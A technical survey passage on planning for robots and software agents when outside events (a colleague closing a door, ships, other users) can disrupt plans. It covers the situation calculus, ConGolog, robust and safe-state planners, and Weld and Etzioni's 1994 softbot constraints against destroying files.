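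If a robot opens the door at second 0, has the parcel in its gripper at 5, sets off at 6 and is through at 9, the history is legal because every action comes before 10, when the door is due to shut. If the parcel is awkward and the robot sets off at 8, it needs until 11. A history that goes straight from StartCross(8) to EndCross(11) isn't legal, because it leaves out DoorShuts(10). Unless another action intervenes, the door shuts at second 10 with the robot in the doorway. Because the definition rules out histories that omit the door closer's action, nobody has to assume separately that it has been included, but the proof still depends on the ten seconds being right. A draught obeys physical laws too, but an author who can't predict it has to treat it like the colleague, as something that may happen at any time.

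McCarthy (2002), in *Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus*, gets a similar result without clocks. An *internal event* has an occurrence axiom, which specifies the situations in which the event happens. An external event has no such axiom, so whoever tells the story has to add it. In McCarthy's example, people decide whether to block the two vents of a room, but once both are blocked, the room gets stuffy without anyone doing anything more. Occurrence axioms can also cover people's actions. McCarthy adds one by which Pat unblocks a vent whenever the room is stuffy, and another by which Mike feels cold and blocks it again, so the vent opens and closes for ever.

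A colleague who can't bear an open door would have this axiom:

DoorOpen(s) → Occurs(PersonCloses, s)

Now the event after Open is always PersonCloses, so the robot never crosses and the plan correctly fails in the model. That is a strong claim about a person, and if the colleague closes the door only now and then, the axiom is too pessimistic. A workable plan may then be rejected, but nobody is hurt. An axiom by which the colleague closes the door only at noon is more dangerous. McCarthy uses circumscription to minimize the events in each situation, so the model includes no closing at eleven o'clock unless the story adds one.

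### Running the colleague alongside the robot

A modeller can now write down any particular history of the robot, the colleague and the door, but a safety argument has to cover all the histories. ConGolog, a programming language based on the situation calculus, can generate them. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque presented it in 1997 as an alternative to planning, in *Reasoning about concurrent execution, prioritized interrupts, and exogenous actions*. A person writes a program for the robot because, as the three explained in 2000, planning from scratch may take too much computation in all but simple settings.

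The robot's program here is the sequence Open, PickUp, StartCross, EndCross. It runs in parallel with a second program, Exo, which represents everybody else. At any point, Exo may perform any exogenous action that is then possible, or stop.

Two predicates define what a program can do. Trans(σ, s, δ, s′) is true if program σ can take one step from situation s to situation s′, with program δ still left to run. Final(σ, s) is true if σ may stop in s. Grosskreutz and Lakemeyer, in *cc-Golog*, summarise the rules, and the one for parallel programs is:

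Trans(par(σ₁, σ₂), s, δ, s′) ↔ ∃γ [Trans(σ₁, s, γ, s′) ∧ δ = par(γ, σ₂)] ∨ ∃γ [Trans(σ₂, s, γ, s′) ∧ δ = par(σ₁, γ)]

In other words, one of the programs takes a step while the other stays where it is. Applying the rule repeatedly produces the histories. At the start the door is closed, so PersonCloses is impossible and Open has to come first. The next step can be PickUp or PersonCloses, and so on. The robot opens the door only once, so the colleague can close it at most once, and if we follow each history as far as it will go there are five:

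| Actions in order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Open, PickUp, StartCross, EndCross | robot and parcel in the corridor |
| Open, PickUp, StartCross, EndCross, PersonCloses | robot and parcel in the corridor, door closed behind them |
| Open, PickUp, StartCross, PersonCloses | door closes on the robot |
| Open, PickUp, PersonCloses, StartCross | robot drives at a closed door |
| Open, PersonCloses, PickUp, StartCross | robot drives at a closed door |

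One can prove from this that the goal is reachable, because some history reaches it. A program that searches for a legal way to run the robot's program to the end also finds such a history. It may return the first row, in which the colleague happens to do nothing, although the program does not control what the colleague does. One can even prove that every finished history reaches the goal without an accident. But in the last three rows the robot never performs EndCross, so its program never finishes and the proof does not cover them. A safety claim has to cover every history, finished or not, and such a claim is false for this program.

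How the program represents checking the door also matters. Suppose the robot checks that the door is open before it sets off. In ConGolog one can write this as a conditional, "if the door is open, StartCross", or as a test followed by an action, "DoorOpen?, then StartCross". Under Grosskreutz and Lakemeyer's rules, a conditional evaluates its condition and takes the first step of the chosen branch in a single transition, so Exo can't act in between. A test is a separate transition, and the colleague may close the door straight after it. The robot therefore sets off towards a closed door in some histories of the second version, but never in those of the first. A physical robot needs time to process a camera image and start its motors, so the second version is the accurate one.

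Neither version prevents the outcome in the third row, where the door closes during the crossing. To prevent it, the robot would need something like a latch that makes PersonCloses impossible. If the robot never sets off before the door is latched, and never releases the latch while crossing, no history contains an accident. But it reaches the goal only if the colleague leaves the door alone long enough for the robot to latch it.

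Running Exo alongside the robot removes the need for completeness of occurrences, since the proof no longer assumes that a particular list of events is complete. The proof still needs completeness of causes, because Exo can only perform actions that somebody has put in the model. If nobody thought of a trolley knocking the door shut, no history will include that event.

Exo is also very pessimistic, because it allows the colleague to do anything possible at any time. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* replaces it with a more specific ConGolog program for outside events. The program can mark some behaviour as abnormal, and the number of abnormalities determines how plausible a history is. For example, it could let the colleague close the door when leaving for lunch and count any other closing as an abnormality. This ranking is a sensible basis for deciding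 what to expect. However, a safety proof based on it is only as reliable as the ranking, and the robot can still hit a closed door in a history ranked as implausible.

ConGolog has more trouble with programs that should react to conditions. Grosskreutz and Lakemeyer give the example of an office robot that delivers mail, says hello whenever it passes a certain room, and interrupts everything to recharge when its battery runs low. Earlier versions of the situation calculus with time required an explicit time for every action, but nobody can supply one for "as soon as the voltage is low". Grosskreutz and Lakemeyer therefore add an action called waitFor, which moves the clock to the first moment when a condition becomes true. For example, a robot that sets off at 50 centimetres a second and waits until it has gone 1,000 centimetres stops after 20 seconds. But waitFor is possible only if the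 model already predicts such a moment, and its conditions concern quantities that change continuously, such as position or voltage, so it doesn't help a robot that is waiting for a colleague to open a door.

The event calculus, by contrast, starts from a single record of events and assumes by default that nothing else happens. If that record contains only the robot's actions, the analysis covers only the first row of the table, and a reviewer has to write four more records to cover the other four rows.

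Shanahan's fuller version of the event calculus can express doubt about a fluent with the predicate Releases, which suspends the default that the fluent keeps its value. If somebody loads a gun, spins the chamber and fires at a turkey, the spin releases the fluent "loaded", and the theory then implies neither that the turkey is alive nor that it is dead. Similarly, Releases(PickUp, DoorOpen, t) leaves open whether the door stays open after the robot picks up the parcel, so the plan no longer passes the check. But whoever describes the actions has to guess at which steps somebody might interfere, as with the cautious delete list in STRIPS. Shanahan also points out that a released fluent is "completely wild" and can change any number of times before the next event.

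### Watching the door

A robot can also deal with outside events by *execution monitoring*, which means checking, while it carries out the plan, whether the world still matches the model. Shakey, the robot for which Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS, did this in the early 1970s with a program named PLANEX. For each step of a plan, PLANEX kept a list of the facts that the rest of the plan depended on. Before acting, it looked for the latest step whose listed facts were all true and continued from there, so it could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that was no longer needed.

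If the colleague closes the storeroom door as soon as the robot has opened it, the state is the same as at the start, and an executor of this kind goes back to Open. If the colleague instead closes the door once the parcel is in the gripper, no step fits, because Open needs an empty gripper. The robot has to plan again, but no plan exists with its three original actions. With a fourth action for putting the parcel down, the planner would return put down, open, pick up, cross.

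Reiter calls plan monitoring a difficult and largely unsolved problem, and notes that the robot can detect a failure only by sensing. He sketches a robot that delivers coffee in an office, checks its clock after every action and recalculates the rest of its schedule. In his example, Joe wants coffee between times 90 and 100 and Bill between 100 and 110. Joe's office is 10 units of time from the coffee machine and Bill's is 8, and the robot carries one cup at a time. If it serves Joe at 90, it is back at the machine at 100 and reaches Bill at 108, with two units to spare. If somebody blocks the corridor for three units, the robot will notice the delay, but no new schedule will get Bill his coffee in time.

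IndiGolog, a successor to ConGolog, builds this way of working into the language. According to the University of Toronto's summary of its Golog languages, it executes a program incrementally, so that planning and sensing can take place between actions. *SmartPM* (Marrella, 2013) uses it to coordinate teams of first responders in a disaster area, who receive their tasks on mobile devices. SmartPM keeps two descriptions of the situation, an expected reality predicted by the model and a physical reality reported by the sensors and responders. If an outside event makes the two differ, the system checks whether the difference invalidates the rest of the process. If it does, SmartPM gives a planner the physical reality as the starting state and the expected reality as the goal, then carries out the resulting plan.

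In the storeroom, the expected reality after PickUp is an open door and a parcel in the gripper. If the door is closed, the repair is to put the parcel down, open the door and pick the parcel up again. The original program then continues with the crossing. A classical planner finds this repair, so the repair plan again assumes that only the robot changes anything. The plan also leaves the door open while the robot picks up the parcel, which is when the colleague closed it the first time. The basic version of SmartPM also stops the main process while it computes and carries out a repair, so the responders have to wait while the fire keeps burning. Marrella proposes a second version in which the other tasks continue.

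All this is often good enough for reaching a goal. The robot may need three attempts at the door, but if there is no deadline and every step can be undone, it loses only time. Preventing harm is different because monitoring detects a change only after it has happened. Suppose a robot drives at one metre a second, looks at the door every half second and needs half a metre to stop. It may travel half a metre before it sees that the door has closed and another half metre before it stops, so it may hit the door if the colleague closes it when the robot is less than a metre away. Driving at a quarter of the speed with the same brakes reduces that distance to about 16 centimetres. After hitting the door, the robot can still back off, open it and deliver the parcel, so a monitor that checks only the goal will record a success even if somebody was standing behind the door.

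A safety proof can rely on monitoring if the robot always has time to notice an outside change and react before it causes harm. The proof must then assume something about the surroundings, such as that a damper keeps a door from closing in less than a few seconds.

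## Planners that model events, and states that stay safe whatever happens

Covering every possible event history soon becomes impractical. Suppose three outside events are possible at each step of a ten-step plan, and each may occur or not. There are then 2³ = 8 combinations per step and 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ histories for the whole plan, a little over a billion, of which a classical planner checks only the one where no outside event occurs.

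How likely that one history is depends on how often events arrive. If they arrive independently at an average rate of λ per second, the probability that none arrives during a plan of t seconds is:

P(no event) = e^(−λt)

To see why, cut the t seconds into n short slices. The probability that a given slice contains no event is about 1 − λt/n, so the probability that none of them does is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as n grows. If events occur once every ten minutes on average, λ is 1/600 per second. A 100-second plan then runs undisturbed with probability e^(−1/6) ≈ 0.85, and a one-hour plan with probability e^(−6) ≈ 0.002.

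Only events that change something the plan relies on count towards λ. The storeroom robot relies on the open door for perhaps nine seconds, from opening it to getting through. If the colleague closes an open door once every ten minutes on average, the probability that a delivery goes undisturbed is 0.985. But with fifty deliveries a day, the probability of a day without any disturbance is only 0.47. The formula also assumes that events are independent, but people's actions are correlated, for example when everybody leaves for lunch at noon.

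### Events with a probability, events with a time

A *Markov decision process* gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ when the agent performs action a in state s. The planner looks for a policy with the highest expected reward. In a 1999 survey of planning under uncertainty, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe two ways to include outside events in such a model.

One is to fold them into the agent's actions. If picking up the parcel takes five seconds, the colleague closes the door in that time with probability 1 − e^(−5/600) ≈ 0.008. *Pick up* therefore gets two outcomes, one with the door still open (0.992) and one with the door closed (0.008). The other way is to keep the event explicit, with its own probability and effects, and let the planner combine the two. If u is the state after the robot's action and before any event, then:

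P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ P_action(u | s, a) × P_event(s′ | u)

The two models can give identical numbers, but a reviewer will find the colleague much more easily in the explicit one. In the folded model, the colleague appears only as a probability of 0.008 in the description of a gripper movement. With either model, one can prove only a bound on the probability of an accident, and that bound depends on the assumed probabilities. If the colleague closes doors twice as often as the engineer assumed, the true risk is roughly double.

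Other outside changes are certain to happen at a known time. PDDL, the standard language for describing problems to planners, represents these with *timed initial literals*, which state that a fact becomes true or false at a given moment. If a caretaker locks the door at six o'clock every evening, the problem description includes this, and the plan has to fit the crossing in before six. Because the change is certain, there is still only one history to check.

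*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) summarises PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that adds continuous processes and exogenous events. Whether or not the agent acts, a process runs for as long as its conditions hold, and an event fires as soon as its conditions hold. Like Reiter's natural actions, processes and events suit a mechanical door closer but not the colleague, who may or may not close the door. For the door closer, a process reduces the door's angle, and an event shuts the door when the angle reaches zero.

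Someone has to specify the events in these planners unless the robot can learn them. *ExoPredicator* (2025) describes a robot that learns models of outside processes from experience and can choose to wait while one of them runs. In the paper's illustration, the robot spills water when it plans with its first model, then updates the model and succeeds with its next plan. Learning from failure is a practical way to find missing causes when mistakes do little harm, but a safety argument has to include the causes of an accident before it happens.

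### Plan as if alone, and replan on surprise

Many planners ignore events and plan again when one disrupts the plan. FF-Replan, by Yoon, Fern and Givan, used this approach on problems with chance outcomes and won the probabilistic track of the International Planning Competition in 2004. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) reports that it was also the unofficial winner in 2006.

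That is less surprising than it looks, because a replanner doesn't need to get through the whole hour without a surprise, which has a probability of only 0.002. Suppose the plan consists of 36 stretches of 100 seconds, and a disturbance spoils only the current stretch. Each stretch succeeds with probability 0.85, so it takes about 1.18 attempts on average. Even if every failed attempt wastes the full 100 seconds, the job takes about 71 minutes instead of 60. The job takes 11 minutes longer, but the planner doesn't have to plan for a vast number of histories.

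The calculation assumes that the agent can repeat a stretch. If there are six disturbances an hour on average and one in a hundred does irreversible damage, the chance of such damage within an hour is 1 − e^(−0.06), or almost 6%, and replanning afterwards does not reduce it. Chrpa and colleagues therefore looked for a way to keep classical planning without this risk.

### States that no event can spoil

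In their model, an exogenous event has preconditions and effects like an action, and it may or may not occur when its preconditions hold. The agent and its surroundings take turns. The agent performs one action or waits, and then any set of events may occur, as long as they don't interfere with one another. A *dead-end state* is one from which the agent cannot reach its goal even if every event goes its way. A state s is *safe* if:

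for every sequence of events e₁, …, eₖ that can occur in s, the state γ(s, ⟨e₁, …, eₖ⟩) is not a dead end

Take the storeroom with the robot's three original actions and a colleague who closes doors but never opens them:

| Robot and parcel | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in storeroom, parcel on the floor | safe | safe |
| Robot in storeroom, parcel in gripper | unsafe | dead end |
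| Robot in corridor, parcel in gripper (goal) | safe | safe |
| Robot in corridor without the parcel | dead end | dead end |

In the one unsafe state, the colleague can close the door when the robot has no free gripper to open it. Giving the robot an action for putting the parcel down removes that dead end and makes the state safe. The robot might still hit somebody with the door, but under this definition of safety, an accident matters only if it makes the goal unreachable. An engineer can correct this by adding "the robot has hit nobody" to the goal. No action can make that true again after a collision, so every collision becomes a dead end.

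An agent often can't reach its goal without crossing unsafe states. Chrpa and colleagues let it cross them only by following a *robust plan*, a sequence of actions that works regardless of which events occur. To find one, the planner keeps a list of facts that events may have made false and another of facts that events may have made true. After each action, it works out which events might now be possible and adds their effects to the lists. It may use an action only if none of the action's preconditions is on the "may be false" list. In the storeroom, "door open" goes on that list as soon as the robot opens the door. Picking up the parcel doesn't need an open door, but crossing does, so the plan isn't robust.

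The complete procedure is:

1. Look for a robust plan from the start to the goal. If there is one, carry it out.
2. Otherwise, find an ordinary plan with at most d unsafe actions in a row, beginning with d = 1 and raising d if there is no such plan.
3. Carry out the longest opening part of the plan that is robust and ends in a safe state.
4. If no such part exists, look for a robust detour to the next safe state on the plan. If there is none either, wait.
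5. Look at the actual state and go back to step 3, until the agent has reached the goal.

An ordinary classical planner can do step 2. Each unsafe action requires and uses up one of d credits, and each safe action restores all of them. Step 1 also becomes a classical problem, in which an artificial action after each real one applies the worst that events could do. If the agent begins in a safe state, it returns to a safe state after every round. In the storeroom, the robot opens the door and then waits beside the parcel for ever. This is inconvenient but correct, because the robot has one gripper and no way to put the parcel down.

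Chrpa and colleagues give the example of an underwater robot that has to take samples at several places on a grid and return to its starting corner. Ships pass through, and a ship that enters the robot's cell destroys it. The planned route crosses the path of a ship twice. At the first crossing, the ship needs 8 steps to block the robot, which needs only 5 to get across, so the robot crosses. At the second, the ship would have enough time to reach the robot, so the robot stops in a safe cell, checks where the ship is, and finds a robust detour behind it. The detour works because the ship only moves forwards.

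They compared this method with three others on six problems of this type and six based on *Perestroika*, a computer game in which the player crosses platforms that shrink, vanish and come back. One rival replans when its next action is blocked and another after every event. The third retreats to the nearest safe state when its next action would bring it too close to a dead end. These are the successes in 100 runs for half of the problems:

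| Problem | Replans when blocked | Replans after every event | Retreats from danger | Moves between safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater 1 | 76 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Underwater 3 | 50 | 47 | 80 | 100 |
| Underwater 4 | 98 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Perestroika 1 | 24 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Perestroika 4 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Perestroika 5 | 3 | 1 | 83 | 100 |

The safe-state method succeeded in all 100 runs of all twelve problems. Replanning after every event did worse than replanning only when blocked on ten of the twelve, so reacting faster did not make up for entering dangerous states. Chrpa and colleagues also tried PRP, a planner that looks for a policy covering every outcome. PRP took 987 seconds to solve the first underwater problem, compared with about 0.4 seconds of planning for the safe-state method, and solved none of the other eleven within half an hour.

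The theory predicts a perfect score, because the simulator draws its events from the same list as the planner. The score confirms that the program works, but it is weak evidence of how the robot would perform at sea. A ship that moves two cells in one turn, or a drifting container that nobody listed, would break the guarantee. There is also a small gap in the guarantee at the start of each robust stretch, because the calculation assumes that no event occurs before the agent's first action. The robot must therefore act on what it sees before anything else can happen.

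*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) uses a different definition of "safe", under which a state is safe if some policy avoids all failure states from there on. An underwater robot in a shipping lane, with a ship three cells away, may be safe by this definition because it can still leave in time, but it isn't safe by Chrpa and colleagues' stricter definition, because events alone can destroy it. The difference matters if the robot's computer may crash or somebody may want to switch it off, because a robot that is safe by the stricter definition can do nothing indefinitely without being destroyed.

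### Working out which states are safe

In the 2020 experiments, experts had to tell the planner which states were safe. Chrpa, Pilát and Med (2021), in *On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena*, showed how to derive the safe states from the list of events in worlds that keep returning to earlier states, such as those where ships go round or platforms vanish and reappear. An event is *reversible* in a state if some sequence of further events restores that state. A ship's move from one free cell to another is reversible, unlike running over the robot.

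Suppose the agent does nothing, and only reversible events can occur in s or in any state that events can reach from s. If s is not a dead end, it is safe. From any state s′ that events can produce, other events can lead back to s, and the goal is reachable from s. The goal is therefore reachable from s′, so s′ isn't a dead end.

To find the reversible events, the program draws a graph for each variable, with its values as points and events as arrows between them. If an event changes a value from x to y and no path of arrows leads back to x, the event is irreversible. If there is a path back, the program checks whether the events along it can occur in that order. This check may miss some reversible events, but deciding exactly whether an event is reversible is as hard as classical planning. In the storeroom, closing the door is irreversible if the colleague only closes doors. If the colleague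 also opens them, it is reversible, and a robot standing at a closed door with a full gripper may still be able to reach its goal.

The 2021 planner also avoids routes on which the agent would wait for a safe moment that can never come. For every action in an unsafe stretch, it counts the steps to the nearest harmful event, and it accepts the stretch only if events can bring about a state in which every action comes early enough. On a 3 × 3 grid with a ship moving up and down the middle column, the underwater robot never has time to cross in the middle row, because the ship is always there or one cell away. It can cross in the bottom row while the ship is at the top, since the ship then needs two steps to become a threat. The planner therefore chooses the bottom row, and the robot waits in the corner until the ship is at the top.

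This planner solved all 16 test problems. The 2020 method solved 5, got stuck in a safe state in 8 and found no plan within ten minutes in 3. The comparison slightly favors this planner, because Chrpa, Pilát and Med chose problems that it could in principle solve. Waiting can also take a long time. In one problem with three ships, a plan of 29 actions took 136 steps on average. The right moment is guaranteed to come only under a *fairness assumption*, that every event that can occur has a real chance of occurring. Weather may satisfy this, but a robot waiting for a colleague to open a door can't rely on it, because the colleague may have gone home for the weekend.

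### Any number of events between two actions

Both methods let the ship move only one cell while the robot moves one cell. Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, call this a strong assumption because actions and events take different amounts of time. They allow any finite sequence of events before the first action and after each one. The ship can then travel its whole lane while the robot moves one cell, so the 5-against-8-step crossing is no longer robust. The robot has to stay out of the lane or dive under it.

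To check a given plan, Chrpa and Karpas use a classical planner to search for events that would make it fail. The planner has to keep the agent's actions in order but may insert events anywhere. It succeeds if the agent's next action becomes impossible or the goal is false at the end. If it can't succeed, the plan is robust. In the storeroom example it would return Open, PickUp, PersonCloses, which is the history a reviewer needs to see. Chrpa and Karpas also had an ordinary planner solve 18 problems while ignoring events, then checked its plans. Only 8 of the 18 plans were robust, although every problem had a robust solution.

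Checking a plan this way generally takes a lot of computation, so they also built a faster method that assumes any fact an event makes true stays true. The method never approves a bad plan, but it rejects some good ones. For example, if a ship has fuel for only three moves, the fast method assumes it can sail for ever. Chrpa and Karpas removed this fault in *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (2026). Their new planner checks which variables nature can change at each point and allows an action only if it depends on none of them. On twelve problems involving ships with limited fuel or dogs on leashes, the fast method reported that no robust plan existed, which was wrong in nine cases. The new planner was right every time. It took 97 seconds on the hardest fuel problem, while the fast method gave its wrong answer in less than a tenth of a second. For a safety argument, though,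 rejecting a good plan is a much smaller problem than approving a bad one.

An agent can carry out a robust plan without observing its surroundings, and a human supervisor can read the plan from top to bottom. But many tasks, including the storeroom delivery, have no robust plan. In *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*, Chrpa and Karpas keep the fixed sequence of actions but give each action a condition to wait for, such as "cross when the door is open". This works if nature is fair and the agent acts in the very state it has just observed, though no physical robot fully meets the second condition. They first checked such sequences and then generated them in *On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (2025). *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-World Applications* (Percassi et al., 2025) instead uses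 a statistical measure of how well a plan reaches its goal under disturbances. This measure is more informative than "no robust plan exists", but it depends on somebody choosing realistic disturbances.

### When the world changes before the plan is ready

All these planners start from a known state, which may be out of date by the time they finish. Fritz and McIlraith (2009), in *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains*, give the example of a football-playing robot that receives new sensor readings ten times a second. A planner that starts again after every change may never finish. If planning takes 10 seconds and a relevant change comes every 2 seconds on average, each attempt has probability e^(−5) of finishing before a change, so the planner needs about 148 attempts on average.

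Their planner repairs its unfinished search instead. For every sequence of actions it considers, it uses regression to express the preconditions, the action costs and the estimated distance to the goal as formulas about the current state, and it indexes the fluents in each formula. For the plan "turn, then drive to the goal", one such condition is that the ball is less than 10 centimetres away. If the ball rolls closer, the condition still holds and the search continues. If it rolls out of reach, the planner re-evaluates only the formulas that contain the ball's distance and reorders its options. If a team-mate moves and no formula contains the team-mate's position, the planner has almost nothing to recompute.

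More changes may arrive during a repair, so each repair has to be shorter than the last for the planner to catch up. Fritz and McIlraith give the example of a planner that needs 10 seconds for its first plan, 8 seconds to take in what happened during those 10, and perhaps 6 for what happened during the 8, until it has caught up. In simulations with quite frequent changes, they found that their method often caught up, and that it had a better chance if it repaired the search immediately than if it finished the old search first. The simulations satisfied their assumption that the world changes less in a shorter time, but one sudden large change can undo the planner's progress.

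The finished plan is optimal for the state in which the robot starts to move. The planner accounts for outside changes that occur during planning, but Fritz and McIlraith assume that no model of future events exists, so the planner still makes the sole-cause assumption about everything that happens once execution begins.

Under a tight deadline, even a repaired plan may come too late. In *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2025) study agents that may have to act before they have found a complete plan. Earlier methods were too pessimistic about the value of continuing a search because they assumed the agent could not act until the search was over. The new estimate accounts for the agent's ability to act while searching. Acting early is sensible for meeting deadlines, but it means a safety reviewer has no complete plan to check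 before the agent acts. One could require each early action to end in a safe state, so that the agent is stuck but undamaged if the search finds no plan.

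## A software agent told not to destroy files (1994)

Chrpa and colleagues' planners keep outside events from ruining the agent's own goal. An agent can also ruin something that belongs to somebody else while reaching its goal. In *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to prevent this with a classical planner. Their agent was a *softbot*, a program that carries out requests by issuing commands to a UNIX computer, as a robot would use its wheels and gripper.

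The softbot itself existed, and Etzioni, Lesh and Segal report in *Building Softbots for UNIX* (1994) that they had described more than forty UNIX commands to its planner. But Etzioni and Weld call the safety features "preliminary and as yet unimplemented" in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994). Weld and Etzioni therefore offer definitions, a procedure and an estimate of how much computation the procedure needs, but no experiments.

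Suppose a user asks the softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes some LaTeX files, the source text of the user's papers, without first copying them to tape. The plan is valid because it reaches the goal. Other plans would have reached it too, but nothing in the goal favors one that keeps the papers.

One remedy is a utility function, which scores every state of the world, but the planner may then have to compare all possible plans to find the best one. Another is to prove in a general logic of time that each action is harmless, which takes too much computation. Weld and Etzioni wanted a method that needed less computation, so they chose simple constraints and the standard assumptions of classical planning. They state these assumptions explicitly: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, its actions are indivisible and have predictable effects, and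 it "is the sole cause of change".

### What the agent may not disturb, and what it must restore

The constraint *dont-disturb*(C) forbids the agent to make C false. For the disk, it is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The variable f stands for any file, so each file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the plan's j-th action. A substitution θ (theta) replaces the variables with particular objects, such as f with paper.tex, and ⊨ means "implies". A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ:

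if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

A planner of this kind may leave the order of some actions open, and every order it permits must then pass the safety check. The proof therefore covers every permitted order of the agent's own actions, but no sequence that includes actions by anyone else.

The agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. If Gore's files should all be unreadable to others but one is already readable, the agent may leave it alone. An agent that changes nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so any set of these constraints is consistent. This is a practical advantage, because ordinary constraints on behaviour can contradict one another, and no algorithm can detect this in every case.

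Some changes are acceptable as long as the agent reverses them. For these, Weld and Etzioni define *restore*(C), which applies only to the final state Wₙ and gives way to the goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Under restore(compressed(f)), the softbot may uncompress old mail to search it, but must compress it again afterwards unless the user's goal contradicts the constraint, such as an order to leave one particular file uncompressed. The user's orders rank above restore but below dont-disturb, so the softbot must refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting files that are not on tape.

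### Four ways to deal with a harmful effect

The planner builds its plan one action at a time. Before it adds an action, it computes violation(E, C) for every effect E of that action and every constraint C. This is the condition under which E would make C false. For example, if the effect is ¬P and the constraint is P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q, because the constraint still holds if Q is true.

Suppose the planner considers *rm paper.tex*, the UNIX command that deletes the file. Its effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), so the test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means the deletion does harm if there is no copy on tape. Whenever the test returns anything other than "false", the planner has to choose one of four repairs.

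| Repair | When it is available | For *rm paper.tex* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | the effect was already true at the start | no, because the file exists at the start | linear in the size of the initial state |
| Confront | the effect occurs only under some condition S, which the planner can make false first | no, because *rm* has no such condition | linear in the size of S |
| Evade | the planner can make sure that the violation condition is false after the action | yes, by copying the file to tape first | the time to regress the condition through the action |
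| Refuse | always | yes, by looking for another way to free space | constant |

Disavowing would work for a temporary file that the softbot had created itself, since that file didn't exist at the start. Confronting would work for a purge command that spares files with a "keep" mark, because the planner could add the mark first. To evade, the planner uses regression. The copy must be on tape after *rm* runs, and since *rm* doesn't affect tapes, it must be there before *rm* runs. Putting it there becomes a new subgoal, and the finished plan is to archive paper.tex and then delete it.

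Once the constraint is in a standard form, the test takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the number of basic facts in the constraint. For *rm* and the tape constraint, that is 1 × 2 = 2 comparisons, so fifty constraints of the same size would need 100.

The number of plans the planner will have to examine is harder to predict. Refusals reduce the number of options, which can speed up the search, but they can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or search forever. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses this difficulty for a related constraint, a condition that must be false throughout the plan whatever was true at the start. Its planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon those paths earlier.

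For restore, the softbot first plans for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then applies the violation test to each effect of the plan and adds a cleanup goal for anything the plan would disturb that was in order at the start. Cleaning can make a new mess, as when wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner tests the cleanup actions too. It abandons any cleanup goal it finds it can't achieve.

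This procedure can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one leaves a permanent mess, the planner may choose the messy one in the first phase and not reconsider. Weld and Etzioni hadn't met this problem in the cases they examined, where most actions are reversible (*uncompress* undoes *compress*, for example). If the agent can also pursue the cleanup goals one after another without undoing earlier ones, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

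### A second user logs in

UNIX computers usually have many users, and Etzioni and colleagues write that the softbot's beliefs frequently go out of date because people log in and out and files are renamed or deleted. They added a separate layer to the softbot for goals that depend on outside events, such as waiting for a print job to finish. The definitions of dont-disturb and restore make no comparable provision for outside events. Formally, Wⱼ is the result of carrying out action j in Wⱼ₋₁, which excludes anybody else's actions.

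We can make room by letting Wⱼ stand for the actual state of the disk and the tape just after the softbot's j-th action. Now suppose a colleague uses the same computer and the same tape:

| History | File on disk at the end | Copy on tape at the end | Whose action broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Softbot archives paper.tex, softbot deletes it | no | yes | nobody's |
| B. Softbot archives paper.tex, colleague erases the tape, softbot deletes the file | no | no | the softbot's |
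| C. Softbot archives paper.tex, softbot deletes it, colleague erases the tape | no | no | the colleague's |
| D. Colleague deletes notes.txt, which was never on tape, and only then does the softbot archive paper.tex | no (notes.txt) | no (notes.txt) | the colleague's |

In history B, the softbot deletes the last copy of the paper, although its planner met every requirement that Weld and Etzioni set. The planner required a copy on tape at the moment of deletion. Planners of this family also check whether any other step in the plan could undo such a condition before the agent relies on it, so the planner would have caught a step of its own that erased the tape, but it doesn't check for erasures by anyone else. When the colleague erases the tape, no harm has been done yet, because the paper is still on the disk.

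The colleague could cause the same loss without touching the tape. After the softbot has archived paper.tex, the colleague might move that file elsewhere and rename an unarchived thesis.tex to paper.tex. The softbot would then delete the thesis, because it deletes whatever file is named paper.tex, and the tape would hold only a copy of the old file.

Checking the tape again just before running *rm* leaves less time for something to change between the check and the deletion, but it still leaves some. Language-model agents have the same problem. An environment assumption that nobody erases the tape or renames files in that directory once the softbot has archived a file would remove the remaining risk. An operator can enforce the first part of this assumption by write-protecting the tape.

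History D shows a fault in the definition. The tape constraint held for notes.txt at the start and is false after the softbot's first action, so by the formula the softbot has violated dont-disturb without touching the file. To comply, it would have to stop the colleague from deleting a file that may well be the colleague's own. Etzioni and Weld do want softbots to block human actions with unintended consequences, but they list this separately, under the name "vigilant". The constraints also lose the advantage of never conflicting. A softbot can now violate one just by waiting, so refusing an order no longer guarantees compliance.

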